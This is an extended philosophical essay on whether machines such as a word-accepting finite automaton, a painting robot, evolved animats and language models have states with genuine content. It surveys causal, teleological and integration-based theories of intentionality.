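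The lamp lights only in q3, but a lit lamp may mean "no", as a warning light on a dashboard usually does. Chalmers's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it needs a mapping for outputs as well as for states, and we can map "lit" to either answer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a system that computes AND or OR depending on who uses its output. A simple case is a gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high stands for "true" and OR if high stands for "false".

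Searle's comparison with chairs has the most force here. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, rejects the terms of Searle's argument but thinks it contains an important point. In Preston's view, devices do compute, but they do so because someone has assigned labels to their internal states, so their computing isn't intrinsic to them.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) takes the opposite view, following the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. It holds that a state's causal role within the mechanism makes it the state it is, regardless of how an observer labels it. This works well for telling q2 from q4, since different letters lead out of them, but it doesn't help with acceptance. q3 has the same causal role before and after the swap, because CAT, CAR and COB still lead to it and it still lights the lamp.

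Another possible physical mark is where the machine comes to rest. Russell thought that a creature's goal is the state in which its restlessness ends. The CAT machine comes to rest permanently only in d, so by that standard its goal would be to read something that isn't one of its words.

The superautomaton does better here because the marks for accepting states affect what it does. Its executive can find the winning states only if the stored table includes those marks. With the original marks, the executive fills in CA? with T or R. If an experimenter swaps the marks, every letter leads to a winning state, so the executive may pick any of the six. Someone who had never seen the lamp could find out which states carry the mark by showing the device enough smudged cards. The device would still pick T or R, the letters it was supposed to expect, even if a critic insisted on calling q3 the rejecting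 state and said that the executive looks for ways to reject.

### Telling a breakdown from a different table

Real devices also malfunction. Suppose rust forms on one contact in the box, so that after CO a B leads to d. An experimenter made the same change on purpose when she removed COB from the machine's vocabulary. If the box is a CAT machine with a fault, then after CO it is in q4, a winning state, and expects one of its words. But if it is now a properly working machine for CAT and CAR, then after CO no input could lead it to accept, and it expects nothing.

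Saul Kripke raised this kind of problem in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains the argument with the help of an ambiguity in the word "function". A thing's function can be what it naturally does, or what someone intends it to do. A natural heart and an artificial one both pump blood, but only the artificial one has an inventor who meant it to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

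1. Every physical realisation of an abstract machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its behaviour never matches the intended table in every case.
2. To say which table it realises, we therefore have to say what it would do if it did not malfunction.
3. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and this is not a physical property. The rusty box malfunctions as a machine for three words, but it runs perfectly as a machine for two.
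4. We therefore need to know which table the box is supposed to realise before we can pick out its malfunctions.

Burgess's example is a calculator that seems to multiply. He invents "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. No one will ever give the calculator a number that large, and if someone did, it would break down long before it finished. What makes it a multiplier with limited powers rather than a perfect nultiplier?

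Kripke also observed that a finite automaton can't multiply numbers of every size, because its memory is limited. The CAT machine avoids this difficulty because a small box has all the memory its table requires, but it can still rust.

Chalmers's test doesn't remove the problem. He requires each transition to be reliable, "perhaps with some restriction ruling out extraordinary environmental circumstances". Without such a restriction, a box that fails once in a million times doesn't realise the CAT machine's table, but applying the restriction requires somebody to decide whether circumstances such as rust count as extraordinary.

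Another suggestion is that a device realises the simplest table that roughly fits its behaviour. Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. The suggestion gives a sensible answer for a one-in-a-million fault, because a table that counted the failure as correct running would be far more complicated. But when a fault is permanent, the simplest table may count it as correct running. A machine for CAT and CAR needs only five states, one fewer than the CAT machine, so the rusty box has no fault according to its simplest table.

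Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal instead to distinctions that exist in nature regardless of what people find simple, like the planes along which a crystal splits. Burgess says he can respond only with an "incredulous stare". It is also hard to see why a machine for three words would fit these natural distinctions better than a machine for two.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a very minor addition to the standard account of computing avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity. One natural addition would be to state the operating conditions in physical terms, for instance that the contacts are clean and the battery is above a certain voltage. It is then a physical fact that the box follows the CAT machine's table when its contacts are clean, and also that it follows the table for CAT and CAR when one contact is rusty. To say that the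 rusty box still expects one of its words after CO, we need a reason to judge it by what it would do if it were clean. The builder's drawings provide one, but nobody drew up plans for the human brain, so Nelson needs a different reason when he applies his theory to people.

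## Whether links to the world can make a state about something

Nobody designed hearts either, yet doctors call some of them faulty. Pumping blood is a heart's function because hearts that pumped helped our ancestors survive, and a heart that can no longer pump still has that function. If parts of the brain have such functions, Nelson can judge a damaged brain by what its parts are for. Many philosophers hope that these functions, or causal links with the world alone, also determine what a state is about.

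Suppose an engineer fits the CAT machine with a camera that reads printed cards, as the scanner did. A card that begins with C takes the machine from q0 to q1. A later card begins with a G whose crossbar has rubbed off, so the camera sends the pulse for C and the machine goes to q1 again. This smudge differs from the ones the superautomaton fills in, because nothing inside the machine registers that the letter was unclear.

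The machine has mistaken a G for a C only if q1 is about Cs, and not about everything that can produce q1.

### Why q1 is not about "C or smudged G"

According to the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this makes error impossible. If a piece of crumpled paper makes someone think of a cat, the theory implies that the thought is about cats or crumpled paper, and is therefore correct. Similarly, smudged Gs cause q1, so q1 is about "C or smudged G", and the machine has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it).

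The scanner example also shows the problem of distance, because the pattern of light and the pulse on the wire cause q1 as much as the printed C does. Yet someone who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, not the light from it, or she would not try to sit on it. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities. They consider 8 basic theories of this type and 240 hybrids.

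One remedy is to count only what causes q1 in normal conditions, with clean ink and good light. This excludes smudged Gs, but not the patterns of light or the pulses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor also asked why a state that means one thing in good conditions should mean the same thing in bad ones. Perhaps q1 means "C" when the ink is clean and "C or smudged G" when it isn't.

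### Dretske on indicating

Fred Dretske started from information. A state R indicates a condition F if and only if

P(F | R) = 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if doorbells in that neighbourhood never ring otherwise. If squirrels start to ring them, the sound no longer indicates a visitor. A state therefore can't indicate something false, so Dretske needed a second idea, representation, to allow for error. Roughly, a state *represents* a condition F if some process, such as learning, gave it control over some movement because it indicated F. The state then has the function of indicating F, and may fail to do so.

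The CAT machine doesn't learn, but we can imagine a version that does. A teacher shows it clean cards and adjusts it until a C at the start, and nothing else, produces q1. That state then helps to control a lamp. On Dretske's theory, q1 now represents that the first letter was a C. If a smudged G produces q1 after the training, q1 misrepresents the G as a C.

The theory can also apply to letters that haven't come yet, because Dretske doesn't require F to cause R. Suppose the training cards read only CAT, CAR and COB. Then q4 indicates that a B is coming, and q2 indicates that a T or an R is coming. If training recruited the states because they indicate this, each state would represent the letters the automaton accepts next, and q4 would misrepresent the next letter on a card reading COT.

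Fodor's main objection is that a smudged G would also have produced q1 if one had turned up on the last day of training. So we can just as well say that the machine learned to indicate "C or smudged G". The teacher meant it to learn C, but if that decides the matter, q1's content depends on the content of her intentions.

Dretske worried about how distant a thing a state has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. If the function of their magnets is to indicate a lack of oxygen, the indication is false, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the indication is correct. In the same way, q1 is not in error if its function is to indicate C-shaped patterns of light.

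Dretske replied in 1986 that a creature can represent something distant if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. A machine that could learn to read a C by touch, and then in other ways, would have no fixed list of patterns that its state might be about instead of the C. Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for all content, only for the kind that explains behaviour.

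### Fodor on which link depends on which

Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, needs neither functions nor a past. A state S means F if:

1. it is a law that Fs cause S;
2. anything else that causes S does so only because Fs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at each moment, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog. The dog salivates at a bell only because it used to salivate at food, but its salivating isn't a thought about food.

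The theory seems to give the right answer for q1. If the engineer disconnects the first wire, neither Cs nor smudged Gs lead to q1 any longer. If she instead fits a sharper lens that picks up the trace of the crossbar, smudged Gs no longer lead to q1, but Cs still do. The link from smudged Gs therefore depends on the link from Cs, and not the reverse, so q1 is about Cs and the machine has made a mistake.

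But the link from Cs could also be broken if the printer changed to a typeface with square Cs, which the camera doesn't recognise. Old-style Gs without their crossbars would still lead to q1. Both links depend instead on the link from C-shaped patterns of light to q1. By Fodor's definition, q1 is then about those patterns, so it is no mistake for the automaton to enter q1 when a smudged G produces one.

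People can recognise a dog in many ways, such as by its look or its bark, but this doesn't obviously help. Any one of these links could hold without the others, so there may be no single link that all the others depend on. By Fodor's conditions, the thought would then mean nothing. Adams and Aizawa raised a similar difficulty about causes that bypass the senses. A microelectrode could produce the brain state for "dog" even if dogs couldn't, just as the engineer could push the relays into q1 by hand.

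### Millikan on what a state is for

Ruth Millikan explains a state's content by what uses the state rather than by what causes it. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger. In general, a state's content is the condition that had to hold, on past occasions, for its users (Millikan calls them consumers) to do what natural selection favoured them for doing. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, but snapping fed its ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's state represents frog food. The state only has to have been right often enough to be useful, whereas Dretske's theory required it to be reliable during recruitment.

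The CAT machine has no ancestors, so we have to imagine some. Suppose boxes of relays run on electricity and copy themselves, with occasional errors. Cards pass beneath them. Nearly all the cards that spell CAT, CAR or COB are live, and the rest are dead. A box in q3 lowers a plug. If the card is live, the box recharges, and if not, it has wasted some of its charge. Boxes that stay charged make more copies, and after many generations nearly all boxes have the CAT machine's table.

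In these boxes q1 has helped the plug do its job only on live cards, so on Millikan's theory q1 presumably represents the card as live. If the crossbar has rubbed off the G on a card that reads GAT, the camera misreads the letter. If that card is dead, q1 is mistaken, as we wanted, but if it is live, q1 is correct despite the misreading.

Paul Pietroski used this kind of result as an objection to Millikan's theory. He imagined creatures called kimu, who were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things produce. These kimu enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to look for it, which saves them from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But today's kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, they would eagerly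 join the crowd.

Millikan accepts that the state means this. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, since a tortoise can look for something nutritious even though nutritional value is invisible.

Karen Neander draws the opposite conclusion. In her view, a perceptual state represents the cause that selection favoured responding to. A frog's state represents small, dark, moving things because its eyes respond to those and not to nutrition. The box's camera responds to C-shaped marks, including a G without its crossbar. The table compares these two contents for q1 with the one most people would probably give it.

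| Card | "This card is live" | "A C-shaped mark came first" | "A printed C came first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, clear, live | correct | correct | correct |
| CBB, clear, dead | mistaken | correct | correct |
| GAT, crossbar gone, dead | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| GAT, crossbar gone, live | correct | correct | mistaken |
| OAT, dead, read as CAT by a damaged camera | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

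Selection can distinguish between some properties that always occur together. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped anyone to survive. Selection can't separate finding live cards from responding to C-shaped marks in this way, because the boxes did the first *by* doing the second, and both helped their ancestors. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists this indeterminacy among the objections to naturalistic theories of content that still have no satisfactory answer. Bergman suggests accepting it, since we already live with vague words. That seems reasonable for frogs and boxes, but it is harder to accept for Anna, who knows the difference between a postman and someone who merely looks like one.

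### Shea on function and processing

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines functions with an account of what goes on inside the system. He starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, in varied circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning with feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism going. A state represents a condition it correlates with if that correlation directly explains how the system's processing achieves the outcome. Shea calls this "unmediated explanatory information". He has a parallel account for states that work more like maps.

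A box's task function is to recharge. Its state q1 correlates with a pulse, a pattern of light, a printed C and, less closely, a live card. The pulse and the light help to explain recharging only because they correlate with printed letters. The card's being live explains why lowering the plug in q3 is useful, but not why q1 should lead to q2 on an A. The processing makes most sense if q1 represents a C in first place and the later states add further letters. So Shea's account plausibly gives q1 the content "a printed C came first", which makes it a mistake to enter q1 on the smudged G. The account can also give q3 a different content, such as "this card is live".

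An opponent can object that we don't need content to explain any of this, just as we didn't need it for Chisholm's cash register. Shea answers that content connects a system's inner states with the distant features of its surroundings to which its behaviour is suited. The box's table doesn't mention live cards, but we can add that q1 usually follows a printed C and that cards beginning with C are often live. It isn't clear what we would gain by also saying that q1 is *about* the C.

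Shea also limits his account to simpler cases than Anna's. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and opens the book with a remark by Martin Davies that correlation and function are unlikely to explain the content of beliefs. Shea's account might still cover the woman who stumbles over the missing stair.

None of these theories has won general agreement. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that even if every such theory failed, it wouldn't follow that nothing is about anything. Nobody has found an exact definition of "pig" either, but that is no reason to doubt that pigs exist.

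### A duplicate with no history

Dretske, Millikan and Shea all make content depend on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that has been a problem for such theories ever since. Particles collide and, by coincidence, form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, known as Swampman. Davidson's closest friends would not notice if Swampman took his place, but Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

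Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, sets out the argument that follows from such theories:

1. A state has content only if some standard makes it correct or incorrect.
2. No such standard applies to something that arose by pure chance.
3. So Swampman's states have no content.

Many people find this absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers in which this was their main reason for not accepting theories based on function.

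Dretske replied with another freak event. A storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody made the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, although we are tempted to call it broken. If our first reaction is wrong about the gauge, it may also be wrong about Swampman.

This is convincing for a duplicate of the CAT machine, and few people would object to saying that its state q1 is about nothing. Swampman is a harder case because he may be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that already looks like an intentional state.

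Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman don't settle whether he has content. In 1700 people would have called any liquid that looked and tasted like water "water", but they might have been wrong, because water is H₂O. Likewise, if content turns out to depend on history in all actual creatures, Swampman has only something that resembles it.

Lalor accepts the first premise but denies that Swampman stays outside all standards for long. Suppose he appears with his hand raised because Davidson was about to wave away a fly. If there is a fly near Swampman too, he keeps waving and follows it with his eyes. The fly is now part of why his movements continue, and Lalor thinks that within moments the states controlling them are about the fly. Shea's list of stabilising processes would probably also let Swampman acquire content during his life, though more slowly.

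A duplicate of Anna who suddenly came into existence at the window would be surprised if the doorbell didn't ring. Fodor's theory doesn't require her to have a past, so it can allow that she expects something as soon as she exists. It is less clear that she expects Anna's postman, since she has never had any contact with him.

### Designed machines and their accepting states

Designed machines also qualify most easily for original intentionality under Fodor's theory. If the right dependences held in the CAT machine, q1 would have original intentionality, even though an engineer had arranged them.

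On the other theories, the origin of a function matters. If q1 has its function only because of the engineer's purposes, its content is derived, like that of the state in Dennett's two-bitser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of original intentionality would be circular if it relied on such functions. So on Dretske's, Millikan's and Shea's theories, the engineer's CAT machine has no original intentionality, but the boxes that copy themselves may have some.

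The boxes also have accepting states that nobody chose. They lower the plug in q3 because doing so kept earlier boxes running. If a copying error made a box lower its plug in every state except q3, the box would soon run down. Chalmers's definition could not rule out this swap. If rust stops a contact from taking a box from q4 to q3 on B, the contact is faulty, because working contacts let earlier boxes recharge from COB cards.

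Learning could have the same effect within one machine. A box might at first lower its plug in random states. Each recharge would strengthen the connection from the current state to the plug, and each failure would weaken it, until q3 controlled the plug. If an engineer decided when to recharge the box, her wishes would help explain how q3 got this role. But by Horst's distinction, q3's content would then be derived only in the causal sense, because the box would keep using q3 the same way whatever she later took it to mean.

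However, lowering the plug in q3 concerns a card the box has already read, whereas an expectation concerns something still to come. Causal theories have trouble with expectation because, as Millikan points out, tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. Her own theory can handle expectation better if a state has effects before the expected event.

Suppose a copying error makes some boxes start warming up the plug as soon as they reach q4. This saves time if a B follows and wastes charge if it doesn't. If the change spreads because a B usually follows, then q4 represents, roughly, that a B is coming. q4 now resembles Anna's expectation, since it prepares for a B and is wrong if a T comes instead. But q4 was already a winning state before the copying error. It gained this content from its new effect on the plug and the history that preserved that effect.

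### A robot with conditions of satisfaction

In *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, Tekülve and Schöner (2024) borrowed Searle's idea of a condition of satisfaction, which is what has to be the case for a belief to be true or for a desire or intention to be fulfilled. They built a neural model of intentional states in which something physical corresponds to this condition.

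Their model controls a simulated vehicle with an arm and a camera. Its virtual world contains buckets of paint and small cubes that serve as canvases. When the robot paints a canvas, the new colour depends on the paint and the canvas's old colour. The robot learns these rules by experimenting and uses them to satisfy its one desire, to paint a canvas a certain colour.

The model consists mainly of fields of simulated nerve activity. Each position x in a field stands for a value of some feature, such as a hue or a location. The activation u at that position changes over time t according to

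τ u̇(x, t) = −u(x, t) + h + Σ sᵢ(x, t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′.

Here τ sets the speed of change. The terms −u and h pull the activation towards a resting level below zero, and the sum adds inputs from the sensors and from other fields. The integral adds the influence of other positions in the same field, where nearby positions excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other. The function σ is a soft threshold, so only active positions have much influence. When the input at a position becomes strong enough, a peak of activity forms there and stays steady despite noise. A peak at "blue" in a colour field is the robot's perception of something blue.

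An intention, such as driving to the yellow bucket, works like this:

1. A node for the intention switches on, and a peak forms in a field at the bucket's location.
2. This field sends a prediction of the outcome to another field, but the prediction is too weak to form a peak there by itself.
3. When the robot stops, its position sensor provides a second input. If the two inputs overlap, a peak forms.
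4. The peak switches on a condition-of-satisfaction node, which switches off the intention.

Another node can register failure. In one simulation, the robot needed a canvas of a certain colour but had none in its memory. A "condition of dissatisfaction" came on, and the robot began to explore. It found an object of the right colour, but the object was a bucket. The robot registered another failure and kept exploring until it found a canvas to paint.

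This improves on the CAT machine because the robot's state specifies an outcome beforehand, affects what the robot does until the outcome occurs, and leads to a different search if it doesn't. But the condition-of-satisfaction node is only a detector. A false reading from the position sensor could switch it on before the robot reached the bucket. A stray current in the node would also end the intention, much as Wittgenstein's punch ended the wish for an apple. In Searle's sense, the condition of satisfaction is that the robot is at the bucket, and no activity in the model guarantees that.

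For perception, Tekülve and Schöner treat the same peak as both the perceptual state and the neural representation of its condition of satisfaction. They allow that such a state may be "in error" if the peak remains after the world has changed. But a smudged G read as a C would be wrong from the start. To explain why, they would have to appeal to a field's connections to the sensors and motors, which they say fix its meaning. Those connections carry the shape of the mark, so the disjunction problem returns.

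The robot's learned beliefs about paint have a better claim to content of their own than its goal does. The designers fixed the colour it desires, and Tekülve and Schöner describe its goal states as "entirely trivial and static". The designers therefore still chose what counts as success for the robot, just as the engineer chose the accepting states.

### Language models

Philosophers also apply these theories to language models, and disagree about whether the models' internal states refer to anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposed standard. A state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

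One argument for reference is that training may supply both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found states in Llama-2 models that track spatial and temporal structure, although such models learn by predicting text. If training preserved those states because they improved the predictions, the states have a function, much as the boxes' states do.

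The same paper also gives the counterargument that being able to map a model's states onto places doesn't show that the model represents those places. Different models may arrange their states in similar patterns while responding to different properties of their input, so we can't tell from the pattern alone what a state is about.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is mainly about the text that models produce, but it also argues that the models cannot store any semantic information.

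## Whether a machine can give its own states meaning

Causes, selection and training all link a state to things outside it. The physicist Jochen Szangolies and Larissa Albantakis, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, think such links are not enough, because they may mean something only to an observer who knows about them. In Szangolies's example, one lamp in Boston's Old North Church meant that the British would attack by land, but only to people who knew the code. Both look for states that mean something to the machine itself. Expanded versions of Szangolies's and Albantakis's essays from a 2017 competition appear in *Wandering Towards a Goal*, edited by Aguirre, Foster and Merali.

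### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Szangolies begins with an old problem about mental pictures. Suppose seeing an apple means having a picture of it in the head. The picture is useless unless something looks at it. If that viewer also works by having an inner picture, it needs another viewer, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the little man who would have to look at the picture.

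Reproduction raises a similar problem. John von Neumann, whom Nelson credited with the idea of a machine that contains a description of itself, wanted to know whether an automaton could build another exactly like it. He also asked whether automata could go on to build more complicated ones, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) recounts. If a machine needed a small model of itself to build a copy, the model would have to include a smaller model, or the copy couldn't reproduce.

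The solution appears in a book that Arthur Burks edited and completed, von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine puts its offspring together from available parts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) labels its components A, B and C. A is a constructor that can build any machine X from a coded description φ(X), B is a copier, and C is a controller. The description is on a tape, and the machine uses it twice:

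1. C switches on A, which follows φ(X) as instructions and builds X.
2. C switches on B, which copies φ(X) symbol by symbol without carrying out any of it.
3. X receives the copy.

Now let M be the machine made of A, B and C, and give it its own description. With an arrow for "builds", the result is:

M + φ(M) → M + φ(M)

The tape describes A, B and C but doesn't describe itself. It doesn't need to, because the copier can duplicate a tape without interpreting it. So no model has to contain a smaller model. According to *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012), all known life has roughly these components, although von Neumann worked them out before the main discoveries of molecular biology. A cell also uses its DNA in two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy when it divides.

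### Szangolies's symbol that reads itself

Szangolies proposes that patterns of activity in the brain could work like von Neumann's machine. On his account, one pattern means to another whatever it causes the other to build. The tape φ(X) therefore means X to the constructor. In a self-reproducing pattern, the tape and the constructor are parts of the same whole, and they build that whole again. So the pattern means itself to itself and needs no further reader.

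Von Neumann's machine includes the constructor that carries out its instructions, whereas a quine, a program that prints its own text, is an inert string of symbols until a computer runs it. Szangolies warns against reading too much into quines. We can make a program print "Socrates is mortal" without producing anyone who believes it.

So far the pattern means only itself. To connect it with the world, Szangolies lets the senses alter the tape. If seeing an apple adds some extra pattern E to the description, the next generation will contain E and pass it on:

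M + φ(M + E) → (M + E) + φ(M + E)

The altered pattern can then produce different actions, for example by triggering the nerve activity that makes an arm reach for the apple. In his earlier work, Szangolies held that a state is about whatever the actions it produces need to succeed, as reaching for an apple needs an apple to be there.

Success alone doesn't single out the apple as what the pattern means, because making apple sauce also requires a working stove. Szangolies suggested adding the pattern's causes as a second criterion. An oddly shaped pear might set off the apple pattern, but you can't make apple sauce from it. The stove is necessary for the sauce but doesn't set off the pattern. Ideally, only the apple both sets off the pattern and is needed for the sauce.

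He later tried to derive a state's outward direction from mathematical logic. Let p be the statement that the machine takes a certain action, g the statement that it reaches its goal, and □ the phrase "the machine can prove that". The machine takes the action if and only if it can prove that doing so leads to the goal:

p ↔ □(p → g)

This rule refers to the action on both sides. But in the logic of provability it is equivalent to a rule that mentions the action only once:

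p ↔ □g

One direction is easy, because if the machine can prove g, it can prove that any action leads to g. For the other direction, suppose p is true. Then the machine can prove that p leads to g. It can also prove that it has such a proof, so by its own rule it can prove p. From these two results it can prove g.

Szangolies takes this to show how self-reference can become reference to something else. The state that produces the action comes to be about the goal, such as getting food, and is no longer about the machine's own action.

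### Whether it reaches anything outside itself

The obvious objection is that a pattern could read itself perfectly and still be about nothing else. The logical argument doesn't answer it. The argument eliminates p from the right-hand side, but g was in the rule from the beginning, and the proof works whatever g stands for. If g stands for the same goal in every rule, the rule for each action also reduces to □g, so the machine may eat the apple if and only if it may throw the apple away. We can avoid this by giving each action a separate statement about its own outcome, but that assumes the connection between actions and outcomes that the logic was supposed to provide.

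Szangolies knows that structure alone does not determine meaning, and he gives his own version of the relabelling argument. He describes a box with four switches and three lamps. We can read the switches as two two-digit binary numbers and the lamps as one three-digit binary number. Suppose the first and last switches are up, the middle two are down, and only the last two lamps are lit.

| How we read the box | Inputs | Output |
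|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "lit" mean 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| "Up" and "lit" mean 0 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| "Up" and "lit" mean 1, but we read each number from right to left | 1 and 2 | 6 |

On the first reading, the box adds the two numbers, and on the second, it also adds 1 to the sum. Nothing in the box makes one reading more correct than the other. Szangolies answers that someone using the box carries a theory of it on the tape in her head, including what "up" stands for. But that theory is made of more symbols, which we could also relabel.

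He accepts that the link between a physical thing and what it represents can't itself be a computation, because we would then need another link to determine which computation it was. His logical version has a related difficulty. Before a machine builds a successor, it has to be sure that it can trust the successor's proofs. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. Each machine would therefore need a stronger system than its successor, and the regress would return.

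To stop it, Szangolies appeals to intrinsic properties, what a thing is like apart from its structure and its relations to other things. He identifies them with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and says that no theory can fully describe them. This may be right, but it gives up what originally made the proposal attractive. Von Neumann's design shows how a description can work without an inner reader who understands it, but not why the description is about apples. To explain that, Szangolies needs either successful action or experience. Nelson can't appeal to experience, because he left feelings out of his theory.

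Reading its own description does surprisingly little to give the CAT machine's states meaning. The superautomaton already has a stored table that its executive uses, but it doesn't copy the table. Suppose an engineer adds a constructor and a copier, so that the machine can build another superautomaton and give it the same description. If she relabels the letters throughout the description, so that the three words are PIN, PIT and PEA, the constructor will still put the same relays in the same places. So the machine's ability to read its own description gives us no reason to say that in q2 it expects a T or an R rather than an N or a T.

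Szangolies's suggestion about causes and success also seems to leave q1 without content. In the boxes that recharge from live cards, a printed C is enough to put a box into q1, but the plug needs a live card, whether or not the card has a C on it. Since being live doesn't put the box into q1, neither condition both causes q1 and is needed for the plug to work.

### Albantakis's two animats

Albantakis also wants meaning that doesn't depend on an observer, but she looks for it in how a machine's parts affect one another. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures called animats, which live in a world 16 units by 36 whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall one at a time, moving left or right as they do, and at each step an animat can move one unit left or right. It must catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its sensors detect a block above them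 at any height, but it also needs some memory to do the task.

Each animat's brain is a small network of logic gates with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Every element is either on or off, and its inputs determine its next state. The brain is therefore a finite automaton with at most 2⁸ = 256 states.

The experiment began with 50 separate populations of animats that had no connections between their elements. In each generation, the simulation favoured animats that caught the right blocks and avoided the others, and random mutations changed their gates and wiring. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had reached a perfect score. Six of these had evolved feedback connections.

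Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats. In one, signals travel only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also send signals to each other. An observer could say that both animats are trying to catch small blocks. She wants to know whether this describes anything in the animats themselves.

One way to find out would be to measure how much an animat's internal states reveal about its surroundings beyond what its sensors reveal at that moment. A simple camera scores zero because it only copies what is in front of it. Larger animats with ten hidden elements scored only about 0.6 bits in a similar task, less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. Her main objection is that the investigator has to choose which features of the surroundings to look for, so the measure detects information that is meaningful to the investigator,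 whether or not the animat uses it.

### What integration adds

Albantakis turns instead to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that includes a way to measure the causes and effects inside a system. Take a gate that is on only when both of its inputs were on. Before we look at the gate, four combinations of inputs are possible. If the gate is on, only one remains, and if it is off, three remain. The gate's state has therefore narrowed down the system's past. Its cause information is the difference between the probabilities of the system's past states with and without knowledge of the gate:

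cause information = D(p(past state | gate's state), p(past state))

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Effect information is the same measure applied to the system's next state. To calculate these amounts, we treat every possible past state as equally likely, as if an experimenter had set the system to each in turn. This lets us tell causes from correlations.

A further quantity, Φ (phi), measures integration, which is roughly how much of this information we would lose by dividing the system at its weakest point. Φ is greater than zero only if every part affects the rest of the system and the rest affects every part. In a network whose connections run only forwards, at least one part is unaffected by the others, so Φ is zero. Albantakis calls the brain of the animat with this kind of network a "cascade of switches". It has no causal boundary of its own, although we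 can draw a line around it.

The other animat's brain as a whole isn't integrated either, because no other element affects the sensors and the motors affect no other element. But its two hidden elements affect each other, so together they have a Φ above zero and form what Albantakis calls a brain within the brain. They can't mean much, and at most could make distinctions such as "same" and "different". Albantakis claims only that the first animat lacks something a goal would require, not that this one has a goal. In a harder task, where animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, evolution produced more integrated brains.

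Two machines could therefore respond in the same way to every input while only one has states that mean anything to it. She says only that the two animats work very similarly, so they are not quite such a pair. But she allows that networks without feedback can in principle do any task, given enough elements and time. Millikan would also find the difference in meaning hard to accept, because selection shaped both animats to catch the same blocks.

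Albantakis replies that we have to ask "what the system *is*, rather than what it *does*". This is reasonable, and Nelson also held that two machines could accept the same inputs and differ in meaning. Block's machine, which looks up its replies, gives us some reason to agree. But while Albantakis's reply explains why behaviour needn't settle the matter, it doesn't explain why feedback should. Even if integration makes a system one thing, its states may not be about blocks. In a discussion with Szangolies, she said that a part gets its meaning from all the other parts together, and that the theory had yet to show how they could fix that meaning. Relabelling is a serious obstacle to showing this, because it leaves every cause and effect inside the system unchanged.

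Her condition also distinguishes machines that Nelson would treat alike. An engineer can build a CAT machine without feedback, using a row of four cells that start blank. Each new letter enters at one end and pushes the earlier ones along. A lamp lights when the row contains a blank followed by CAT, CAR or COB. If letters arrive one per step without gaps, this device accepts the same three words as the box of relays. After CA, a T or an R would make it accept, so it is in q2, but its Φ is zero. A box whose relays hold one another in position might have a higher Φ, depending on its wiring, which the CAT machine's table doesn't specify. By Nelson's definition both devices expect the same thing, but on Albantakis's view q2 could mean something only to the relay box.

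The machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs feedback to handle strings of every length. A fixed network without feedback can respond only to a limited number of recent letters, but changing the first letter of a very long string from a to b changes whether the number of a's is even. Feedback doesn't guarantee a Φ above zero, since a single element that feeds back only to itself has no other parts to affect.

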